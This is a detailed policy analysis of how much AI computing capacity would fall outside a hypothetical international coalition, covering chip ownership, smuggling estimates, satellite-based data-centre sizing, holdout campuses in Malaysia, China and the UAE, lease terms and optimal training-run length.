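Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the largest US cloud companies owned more. Google owned about 25%, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

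China's 5% share includes Huawei's chips and legal purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips, but excludes smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are already in the world total because Nvidia sold them, but ownership figures count them under the wrong buyer. China's legal purchases and domestic production come to about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the central estimate for smuggling raises its share to about 9%, and the ends of the interval give 7% and 14%.

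That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 10% for hardware located in China, which it derived from customs records and domestic production. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since the two estimates cover different periods. Customs records can also include some smuggled hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A separate Epoch AI dataset of known chip clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but it covers only part of the world's hardware.

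None of these figures includes the overseas hardware that Chinese companies rent. Including it would better reflect what Chinese developers can train, but the coverage gap depends on where the hardware is. Malaysia, for example, has some of the largest known AI data centres outside the US, and they count towards the gap unless Malaysia joins the coalition.

If every country except China joined the coalition, the relevant share would therefore be roughly 10%, about twice the ownership figure. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could complete twelve training runs the size of Grok 4's in three months, assuming the chips were running and suitably networked.

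Ownership matters again if the screening duty exempts companies that use their own chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which leaves about 2.5 million for in-house use. Meta owned 2.3 million and has no cloud business, and xAI's two main sites had about 550,000. Together, these in-house chips make up more than a quarter of all AI chips sold by then. Epoch AI thinks many of them run recommendation algorithms rather than frontier models. Even so, an exemption for in-house use could leave more hardware uncovered inside the coalition than China has.

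### What the open data miss

The data behind these shares are good enough to show that the US has far more hardware than China, but much less useful for telling whether a coalition covers 99% or 99.9% of the world's chips.

Most of the confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The totals exclude chips from smaller designers and most chips sold before 2022. They also include retired chips, though Epoch AI expects this to make little difference. Huawei's chips may do less useful work than their specifications suggest, so China's effective share could be lower than its nominal share.

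A single revision to an estimate of world capacity can be larger than the gap a coalition is trying to measure. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*. At about 0.67 H100e per chip, the revision removed about 740,000 H100e, almost 4% of the world total at the end of 2025. A three-month training run of Grok 4's size needs less than a quarter of the amount removed.

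Locating the chips is even harder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track location, and it assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to an "Other" category of owners. Satellite images and building permits help with large sites, but in September 2026 Epoch AI's database of data centres covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. A data centre with 33,000 H100e, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, could easily be missing from the database.

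The data gaps are probably worst for the countries most likely to be holdouts. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because so little information is available. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes that dataset, says that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, though it found no effect on the dataset's coverage. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk's attempt to count every chip China had obtained by any route, says the question in its title is still unanswered.

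Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI made one estimate by adding up the cases in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100e in all, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found somewhere between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, a range based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made another estimate by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, are fairly close, but both have wide intervals. The combined interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than 6% of the world total.

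A coalition therefore can't rely on open data to verify a promise of 99% coverage. It would need chip designers to report their deliveries and data centres to declare their installed chips, so that it could look for chips that were sold but not declared. Holdouts would have no duty to declare their chips, which are the ones the coalition most needs to count, so it would have to rely on delivery records, satellite images and intelligence.

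## The largest uncovered campus as a measure of the gap

A country's total includes chips in many separate buildings, which a developer may be unable to use together. Developers have mostly trained their largest models at single sites, so a coalition could set the totals aside and look at the biggest site outside its rules. This measure counts the H100e at that site that one customer could use for one training run. It converts directly into the size of a run:

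largest run = usable H100e at the site × months × 10^21 FLOP

The answer is the same whether the campus is the only data centre in its country or one of hundreds.

### Why training favours one site

A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 8,000 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, so a developer has to divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange intermediate results, and the amount of traffic depends on how the developer divides the work.

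A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in 120 layers that every piece of text passes through in order. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 800 gigabytes (GB). An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model doesn't fit on one.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the computation can continue. They typically do this four times per layer, twice on the forward pass through the model and twice on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. If a model has 120 layers and represents each token by 16,000 numbers, a document of 8,000 tokens involves 256 megabytes (MB) per exchange, or 123 GB over all 480 exchanges. With eight chips and the usual method of combining results, each chip sends and receives about 430 GB in total.

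The arithmetic for that document takes eight H100s about 6 seconds. (Eight H100s couldn't hold the whole model, but if several groups of eight share the layers, the ratio of traffic to arithmetic stays the same.) *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's link between neighbouring chips, as up to 900 GB per second per chip. An ordinary PCIe 4.0 connection carries 64 GB per second. The traffic therefore takes about half a second over NVLink and nearly 7 seconds over PCIe, which is longer than the arithmetic takes.

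Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. The groups pass on only the data that crosses the boundary between blocks, which in this example is 256 MB forward and 256 MB back per document. The drawback is idle time, because the last group has to wait for the first document to reach it, and the first group runs out of work before the batch is finished.

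In data parallelism, the developer runs many copies of the model, each on different text. At the end of every step, the copies average their proposed adjustments, one number per parameter, so each copy has 800 GB to share. This exchange happens only once per step, and each chip handles only a slice of the data, about 6 GB if a copy occupies 128 chips, which eases the load. But no copy can start the next step until the slowest has finished the current one, so a single faulty machine can delay thousands of others.

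Large runs combine these methods according to the speed of the available links. They keep tensor parallelism within a server or a rack, where the links are fastest. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and NVLink connects all of them. Between racks, a chip typically has about a tenth of the bandwidth it has within the rack, which is enough for pipeline and data parallelism. Links between buildings on the same campus can be about as fast as those between racks if the owner lays enough fibre.

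Chips have to share a few fibre lines to communicate over long distances. If 100,000 chips share a line that carries 10 terabits per second, each chip gets 12.5 MB per second, thousands of times less than it has within a building. Developers can cut the traffic between sites considerably, with some drawbacks, but they don't need to if they use a single campus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the growth in training compute had come mainly from larger supercomputers, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025.

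### How large single sites have become

In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on ten record-holders whose sizes are estimates. When Epoch AI varied the data to reflect that uncertainty, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

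The largest campus is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis and owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100e, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.02 million, and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 818,000. Colossus 2 is about four times as large as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta was in late 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater could then do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month.

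All of Colossus 2 could complete 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, more than three times Nesov's earlier estimate for the largest models of 2026. Campuses now have more compute than known final training runs need, partly because the same sites serve customers and run experiments. A holdout's campus can therefore be much smaller than the largest one and still be big enough for a frontier run. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e in February 2025, enough to match Grok 4's run in three months.

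The record size may not increase much for a while. In its June analysis of the trend, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to help restore the trend, but in October it cut that site's projected size from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

### Estimating a campus from outside

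Most operators don't publish how many chips they have, so outsiders start with the cooling. A large AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment has to extend outside the buildings or onto the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and from this work out the electrical power of the computing equipment. They then infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time:

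number of chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking

H100e = number of chips × speed per chip ÷ speed of an H100

Analysts can check power estimates based on cooling equipment against local permits, company filings and drone footage. At Colossus 2, a September 2025 image showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches this first phase to a SpaceX filing that describes about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips using roughly 210 MW. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

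Epoch AI expects its computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time for record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for others. This is accurate enough to tell a 500,000 H100e campus from a 50,000 H100e one. A coalition can't make the same distinction for a country's total without knowing about every building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellite imagery as one way to verify future AI agreements.

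Smaller campuses are a bigger problem because, according to Epoch AI, sites below 100 MW are harder to find. A site with recent Nvidia chips has about 1,250 H100e per megawatt, so a 100 MW campus would have around 125,000 H100e. That is enough for 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would take only 27 MW, and newer chips will lower the power needed further.

### Malaysia, China and the UAE

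No coalition exists yet, but the data on individual campuses show what three possible holdouts could do.

The Malaysian example is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, across the border from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the electricity and water they used, and operators moved to Johor for its cheap land and plentiful energy (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100e, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. Satellite images from early 2026 support only 282,000 of these. Epoch AI inferred the rest from the state of four unfinished buildings in April, allowing six months for the operator to finish them and bring them to full capacity.

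At the full figure, Nusajaya could complete 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, more than Nesov's earlier estimate for the year's largest models. With the 282,000 H100e that the images support, it could complete 8.5 × 10^26, still well above Grok 4. Yet the whole campus makes up less than 2% of the roughly 35 million H100e running worldwide. A coalition that measured its coverage by share of world compute might therefore treat Malaysia's absence as negligible and leave uncovered a campus that could train any model known to exist.

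China, by contrast, hosts about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but the campuses that outsiders have identified there are modest. For example, Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, roughly 2% of China's stock, and expects about 104,000 once another building opens in late December. On paper, 81,000 H100e can do 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is above California's 10^26 threshold but below Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 as first trained.

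The changelog lists Huawei's campus at Wuhu at 53,000 H100e and Envision's at Ulanqab at 48,000. Such figures can change a lot. The site data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the size record list Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e, which would make it the largest of the four, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* now gives 32,000. The lower figure fits the chips Epoch AI thinks Zhangbei uses, which are Nvidia H20s that Nvidia slowed to comply with US export limits. Horinger gets about two and a half times as much computing as Zhangbei from the same power. The revision reduces Zhangbei's three-month run from 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP to slightly less than 10^26.

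Epoch AI could also have missed a larger Chinese campus, since it has searched most thoroughly in the United States. China's position could change quickly if US policy changed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warns that exports of three million H200 chips could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

The UAE example is still mostly a plan. In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the first data centre there as still under construction in mid-November 2026, with no chips running. Epoch AI expected two buildings with 253,000 H100e to open around 1 December, but its newest satellite image was a year old. Those two buildings could perform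 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 2.02 million H100e in January 2028, enough for 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be too high, because reported export agreements suggest that the Emirati company G42, its American partner Oracle, or both can buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. One year's quota of B300s is about 250,000 H100e, almost exactly the campus's projected size at opening. A second year's quota of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would add roughly 900,000 H100e, using the conversion in Epoch AI's data for other sites. If the quota is real and covers the whole site, the campus would have only a little over half the projected compute by January 2028.

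| Campus | H100e | Three-month run at 40% utilisation | Largest target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | Largest 2026 models (Nesov's earlier estimate) |
| Nusajaya, buildings confirmed by images | 282,000 | 8.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 2.4 × 10^26 | SB 53 threshold |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings (opening unconfirmed) | 253,000 | 7.6 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
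| Stargate UAE, projected for January 2028 | 2.02 million | 6.1 × 10^27 | All the 2026 final-run targets |

Epoch AI's usual error would make little difference. If Nusajaya were smaller by a factor of 1.5, it could still do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. The assumption that every campus can run its chips at 40% utilisation is a larger source of error, and it matters most for Horinger.

### What Chinese chips deliver in training

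Nearly all of Horinger's chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each has about three-quarters of the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, and far fewer developers have used Ascend chips than H100s for large training runs. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

The best evidence of what Chinese chips can do is LongCat 2.0, a model that the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that the run took about 10^25 FLOP. They multiplied six operations by the 48 billion parameters active for an average token and by 35 trillion training tokens. This would put LongCat at the EU threshold and a tenth of California's.

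Meituan didn't name the chip, but it disclosed that each one had less than 80 GB of memory, which rules out the 910C and points to the older 910B or something similar. Meituan says the run finished without the developers having to go back to an earlier saved version. It hasn't said how long the run took, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate about 33 days.

That estimate assumes the chips achieved 30% utilisation while training was making progress. Huawei has reported that figure for its own run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Failures, restarts and delays also take time, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that training made progress for only 40% to 75% of the period. These assumptions imply an overall utilisation of 12% to 22.5%, compared with the 40% in the worked examples here.

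At those rates, a three-month run at Horinger would total between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, down from 2.4 × 10^26. LongCat's estimated pace implies a similar total. Horinger has about 4.3 times the peak speed of 50,000 910Bs, so a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 80 days if Horinger ran as efficiently as LongCat's cluster. Nobody has shown that it would, and Horinger has more than twice as many chips as LongCat used.

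Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate that one Nvidia GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training as an Ascend 910C. Its peak 16-bit speed is only 3.3 times as high, so counting in H100e probably overstates an Ascend campus's training capacity by a factor of two or three relative to an Nvidia one.

Slower links and weaker software both contribute. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's link between chips has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink. They also report that developers find its software, CANN, unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to big customers to help move their training code. Their account dates from July 2025, before LongCat, and some of these problems have presumably eased. Meituan worked around the hardware by dividing its model in six ways and connecting its machines in groups of up to 48, which it says raised training speed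 by about 30%.

Leading Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of its V4 model's training, but this may not have included pre-training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. On paper, these chips would amount to about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now, but DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its models and has no current plans to train on them.

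Horinger's Chinese chips make it a poor match for the largest American campuses, but it is probably sufficient to train some models that a coalition would worry about. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Western commentators have described as frontier-class, may have needed only about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, if Moonshot used as much data as Meituan did for LongCat. Horinger could do a run of that size in about three weeks at LongCat's pace.

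### How much of a campus one developer can use

Campus figures count all the chips at a site, and several companies may be renting them. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, operators can divide a data centre among several users and many jobs. DayOne offers its sites to large cloud companies and other businesses, according to its *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* page, so Nusajaya may have several tenants. Outsiders don't seem to know who owns the chips there.

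Dividing up Nusajaya would lower the figure, but perhaps not by enough. Epoch AI estimates that its four newest buildings have about 75,000 H100e each. A tenant with one of them could do 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months.

A campus can also change tenants faster than a new one can be built. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site's owner had built it to train its own models. If one customer can take over a whole campus by signing a contract, a coalition should probably count all the chips a single tenant could obtain, even if several tenants share them today.

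A campus may also lack the network links for a single large run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network joins them. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster in operation, excluding Google's. Epoch AI's data for that month show about 300,000 H100e at New Carlisle and 210,000 at Colossus 1, so the largest campus was apparently not the largest cluster.

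Horinger has a similar uncertainty, because its AI buildings are in two zones. The southern zone has about 62,000 of the site's 81,000 H100e. If no fast link joins the zones, the compute available for a three-month run falls by about a quarter. A site built to serve models might also have slow links between racks, since copies of a model that answer different users exchange little data. Satellite images can't show how fast the links are, though records of network equipment sales might.

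Mixed chips cause a related problem. A run that divides its work evenly can go no faster than its slowest chips, and chips from different manufacturers use different software and links. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that there is limited public evidence of anyone training one model across several makers' chips. The mix at Nusajaya matters little, because the H100s are probably in the two oldest buildings, which hold only 6% of the campus's capacity. Huawei's Wuhu campus has four kinds of chip, including Nvidia's H20. By peak speed, no single kind supplies more than about 17,000 of the campus's 53,000 H100e. A developer limited to one kind could do 5 × 10^25 FLOP there in three months, a third of the figure for all four kinds combined.

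Measuring campuses in H100e can also mislead. ChinaTalk calculates the unit from peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, and warns against relying on speed alone. Using 8-bit speed matters little for 16-bit training, but Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which roughly double an Nvidia chip's speed. The 910C has no hardware for that format. Its 8-bit rating is for integer arithmetic, which is better suited to running a finished model than to training one. Nusajaya could therefore do up to 3.5 × 10^27 operations in three months if its developer trained in 8 bits, while Horinger would get no such speedup.

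A campus in a holdout country may still be subject to outside rules. Advanced Nvidia chips need a US export licence in many countries, and a licence can require the operator to screen its users, as the January 2026 rule on sales to China does. If the terms for Stargate UAE match what the coalition requires of its members, the campus is covered in practice even if the UAE never joins. The US can also regulate OpenAI, the expected user, directly because it is an American company.

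The US could also refuse to license more chips, which is a serious threat to a campus meant to grow eightfold in just over a year. US leverage over Nusajaya is harder to judge while the chips' owner is unknown. The US has almost no leverage over Horinger, because Huawei owns the site and makes the chips.

The largest uncovered campus can also shrink without any reduction in hardware. After Iranian attacks during the 2026 war, the UAE began revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE intends to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. If it divided the projected 2.02 million H100e equally among ten sites, the largest uncovered campus would shrink to 202,000 H100e, and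 the largest three-month run at one site would fall from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 6 × 10^26. Each site could still match Grok 4's training compute. A treaty limit on campus size would give other holdouts a reason to split their sites in the same way.

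## Accelerator-months as a measure of the gap

Splitting a campus limits how much hardware a developer can use at once. The developer can make up for this by using less hardware for longer, which neither a country's share of world capacity nor the size of its largest site would reveal. The examples so far have also mostly assumed that a developer gets every chip at a site and keeps it for three months. Counting in accelerator-months replaces both assumptions with quantities that a coalition would have to find out:

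available accelerator-months = uncovered H100e one customer can obtain × months it can keep them

A 10^26 FLOP run takes 100,000 accelerator-months. Suppose one holdout hosts 200,000 H100e, all leased to other companies under contracts that nobody can break before 2029, and a second hosts 40,000 H100e whose only tenant leaves next month. A developer looking for chips now would get nothing from the first holdout, even though it has five times as much hardware. Once the tenant leaves the second, the developer could use those chips for three months and get 120,000 accelerator-months, enough for the run.

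### Installed chips and available chips

Some installed chips aren't running. Epoch AI estimates that running capacity at Colossus 1, the older of the two large Memphis sites, fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for several weeks in autumn 2025. The owner was replacing the cooling equipment and had apparently not yet connected a third substation. Operators also keep spare machines and take others offline for repairs.

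Many running chips are already leased long-term. The start-up Reflection AI, for example, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). Customers also reserve capacity before it is built. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. A half-built campus in a holdout may also have no room for new customers.

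Tight supply raised the price of a GPU-hour by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Few chips sit idle in such a market, which is somewhat reassuring for a coalition. But a current tenant can leave or lose its lease, and in the best-documented case a new tenant took over very quickly.

### The Colossus 1 rental

By the time Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, according to its share-offering documents, as quoted on Willison's blog (2026). Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Anthropic could thus take over, within weeks, a site it did not own, whereas building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

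The contract shows how hard it is to say how many months of compute a customer has. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that the June terms ran through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month and covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two Memphis sites. After the first three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could count on only six months. Six months of Colossus 1 is about 1.7 million accelerator-months, or 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than Nesov's earlier estimate for the largest models of 2026. Three years would be about 10 million accelerator-months.

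An occupied campus may also become available soon if its lease has a short notice period. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers". A coalition should therefore treat chips leased on 90 days' notice as available in three months, which leaves a new customer nine months of use within a year.

Having the chips doesn't guarantee that a tenant can train on them. Anthropic, which rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, said the new capacity would serve its subscribers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Those problems would matter less to a tenant who used only Colossus 1. About 200,000 of the site's GPUs are H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, and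 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there in February 2025. If the network could support one run on all the older chips, a tenant would have about 1.2 million accelerator-months in six months without using the 30,000 newer B200s.

### Trading chips for time

The same 10^26 FLOP run can take several forms. The power figures assume recent Nvidia chips, at about 1,250 H100e per megawatt.

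| Length of run | H100e needed | Power of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 100,000 | 80 MW |
| Three months | 33,000 | 27 MW |
| One year | 8,300 | 7 MW |

The one-year run fits in a small data centre, far below the 100 MW at which sites become easier to find by satellite. The cluster could also be too small for an agreement to require its operator to register it.

At a constant price per chip-hour, all three versions cost the same to rent. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The longest training run* that falling prices give renters a reason to prefer short runs. A renter can wait and then use many chips just before its deadline. A year on 8,300 H100e is therefore mainly an option for a developer who can't get a bigger cluster or doesn't want anyone to notice one.

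More accelerators cannot fully make up for less time when a run is very short. In theory, 3 million H100e could do the work in a day, but each extra copy of the model adds text to every training step. Beyond some point, the extra text barely improves the step, and the model still needs many steps in sequence.

Even a small cluster needs enough memory to hold the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store proposed adjustments and running averages as well as the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs 6,400 GB, or the memory of 80 H100s, and one with 5 trillion needs the memory of 1,000. Intermediate results take up more. Memory is thus unlikely to prevent a year-long run on 8,300 H100e, but it could seriously constrain a much smaller cluster.

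### The longest run worth doing

Time is a more important limit, because a developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start. Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer that has a fixed deadline and wants the most training compute for its money. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips.

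If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, chips bought L years before the deadline are worse than the newest ones by a factor of e^(−gL). They run for L years, so the total work they do is proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g. Improvements in software and growth in the developer's budget also reward waiting, and their rates add to g:

maximum time = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

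Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so something that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69. If hardware performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. One divided by 2.67 is 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

The hardware figure hardly affects the answer. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which gives 4.4 months. The software figure is far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Tenfold growth would shorten the maximum to 3.1 months, and twofold growth would lengthen it to 5.3.

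Whether spending belongs in the formula depends on whether a developer can add new chips during a run as its budget grows. If it can, it doesn't have to wait for the money before starting. Epoch AI thinks this is possible with some engineering effort, and its main estimate leaves spending out. Using 1.35-fold growth for hardware and threefold for software, it gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

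Longer runs are possible but less efficient. At the growth rates in the 4.5-month example, a 12-month run delivers about half as much useful training by the deadline as the best schedule. If the developer's budget isn't growing, it delivers 93% as much. A developer who has other reasons to use a small cluster might accept that loss.

### What a slowdown does to small clusters

If coalition members agree to slow AI development, they may hold their spending flat, and training methods may improve more slowly. A developer in a holdout then gains less by waiting, because much of the software progress it could copy comes from the coalition. Competitors are also less likely to overtake it during its run. The table shows how the formula's answer changes, assuming hardware still improves 1.37-fold a year.

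| Software growth per year | Spending growth per year | Longest worthwhile run | H100e for 10^26 FLOP at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.5 months | 22,000 |
| 3-fold | None | 8.5 months | 12,000 |
| 1.5-fold | None | 17 months | 6,000 |
| None | None | 38 months | 2,600 |

In the third row, the smallest cluster worth using is about a quarter of the size in the first. A coalition that slows its own members would therefore have to worry about smaller uncovered sites. Export controls can also reduce this minimum size, because a holdout that can't buy next year's chips gains nothing by waiting for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* suggests that runs could exceed a year if developers expected slower progress or slower growth in investment.

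The formula assumes a developer who wants the strongest possible model by a deadline. A coalition may be more worried about a developer who has a fixed cluster and wants a particular capability as soon as possible. Suppose the developer has 4,000 H100e and the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Training would take 25 months if it started now. If better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year, the developer would finish sooner, in 20 months, by waiting nine months and then training for eleven. If they cut it only 1.5-fold a year, waiting would not help. In both cases, a cluster that looks too small today reaches the capability in about two years or less.

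### How long real runs last

Developers don't seem to choose the length of their runs by this formula. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 study by a student working with Epoch AI, examined 95 past runs. On average, these runs used chips released two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the work done per dollar. Longer runs also did much more work per dollar spent on chips, so many developers could have done better by training for longer. The study concluded with over 95% confidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers made these decisions.

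The longest run it found lasted six months, which is consistent with most versions of the formula. Sevilla replied that he still thought a limit of about a year was plausible. He thought that in practice developers mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

Leading models have typically trained for about three months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported by Transformer. An H100 is about three times as powerful as an A100, so the cluster amounted to roughly 8,300 H100-equivalents (H100e). A developer who ran a cluster of that size for a year could reach 10^26 FLOP.

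Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. On that trend, it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. A year-long run would still be unusual. But the companies in these datasets could mostly get larger clusters when they wanted to finish sooner, so their choices are weak evidence of how long a developer without that option would train.

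Hardware failures are less of an obstacle to a long run on a small cluster than to a short run on a large one. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 machines, failures kept it from running for more than a day or two at a time, according to a logbook that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If each machine had eight chips and failures were as frequent per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 15 to 30 minutes, and one of 8,300 every three to six hours. The two clusters would have about the same number of failures over a 10^26 FLOP run, but each failure would idle far fewer chips on the smaller one. Developers have since become better at recovering from failures, which helps clusters of both sizes.

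Mistakes are a bigger problem for the slow developer. If it discovers halfway through a run that a bug has ruined the model, it loses six weeks of a three-month run but six months of a year-long one. A landlord or a government also has more time to end a longer run, for instance by cancelling a lease or cutting off spare parts.

### Contracts and occupancy

Satellite images and Epoch AI's customs data help outsiders locate chips, but they don't show who is renting them, when the lease ends or whether the owner can end it early. Heat from a building might distinguish a busy site from an idle one, but a training run and a chatbot with many users could give off similar heat.

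This information is scarce even in the United States. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other uses.

The Colossus terms became public largely because SpaceX and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, but SpaceX argued to the regulator that it didn't have to file the actual contracts. In October, Anthropic disclosed that the companies had since amended the deal. Anthropic would now spend up to $120.5 billion, and neither side could give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. Anyone relying on the June terms would have thought Anthropic could leave by early November 2026, about five months before the new terms allowed. SpaceX's filings after June don't mention Anthropic by name.

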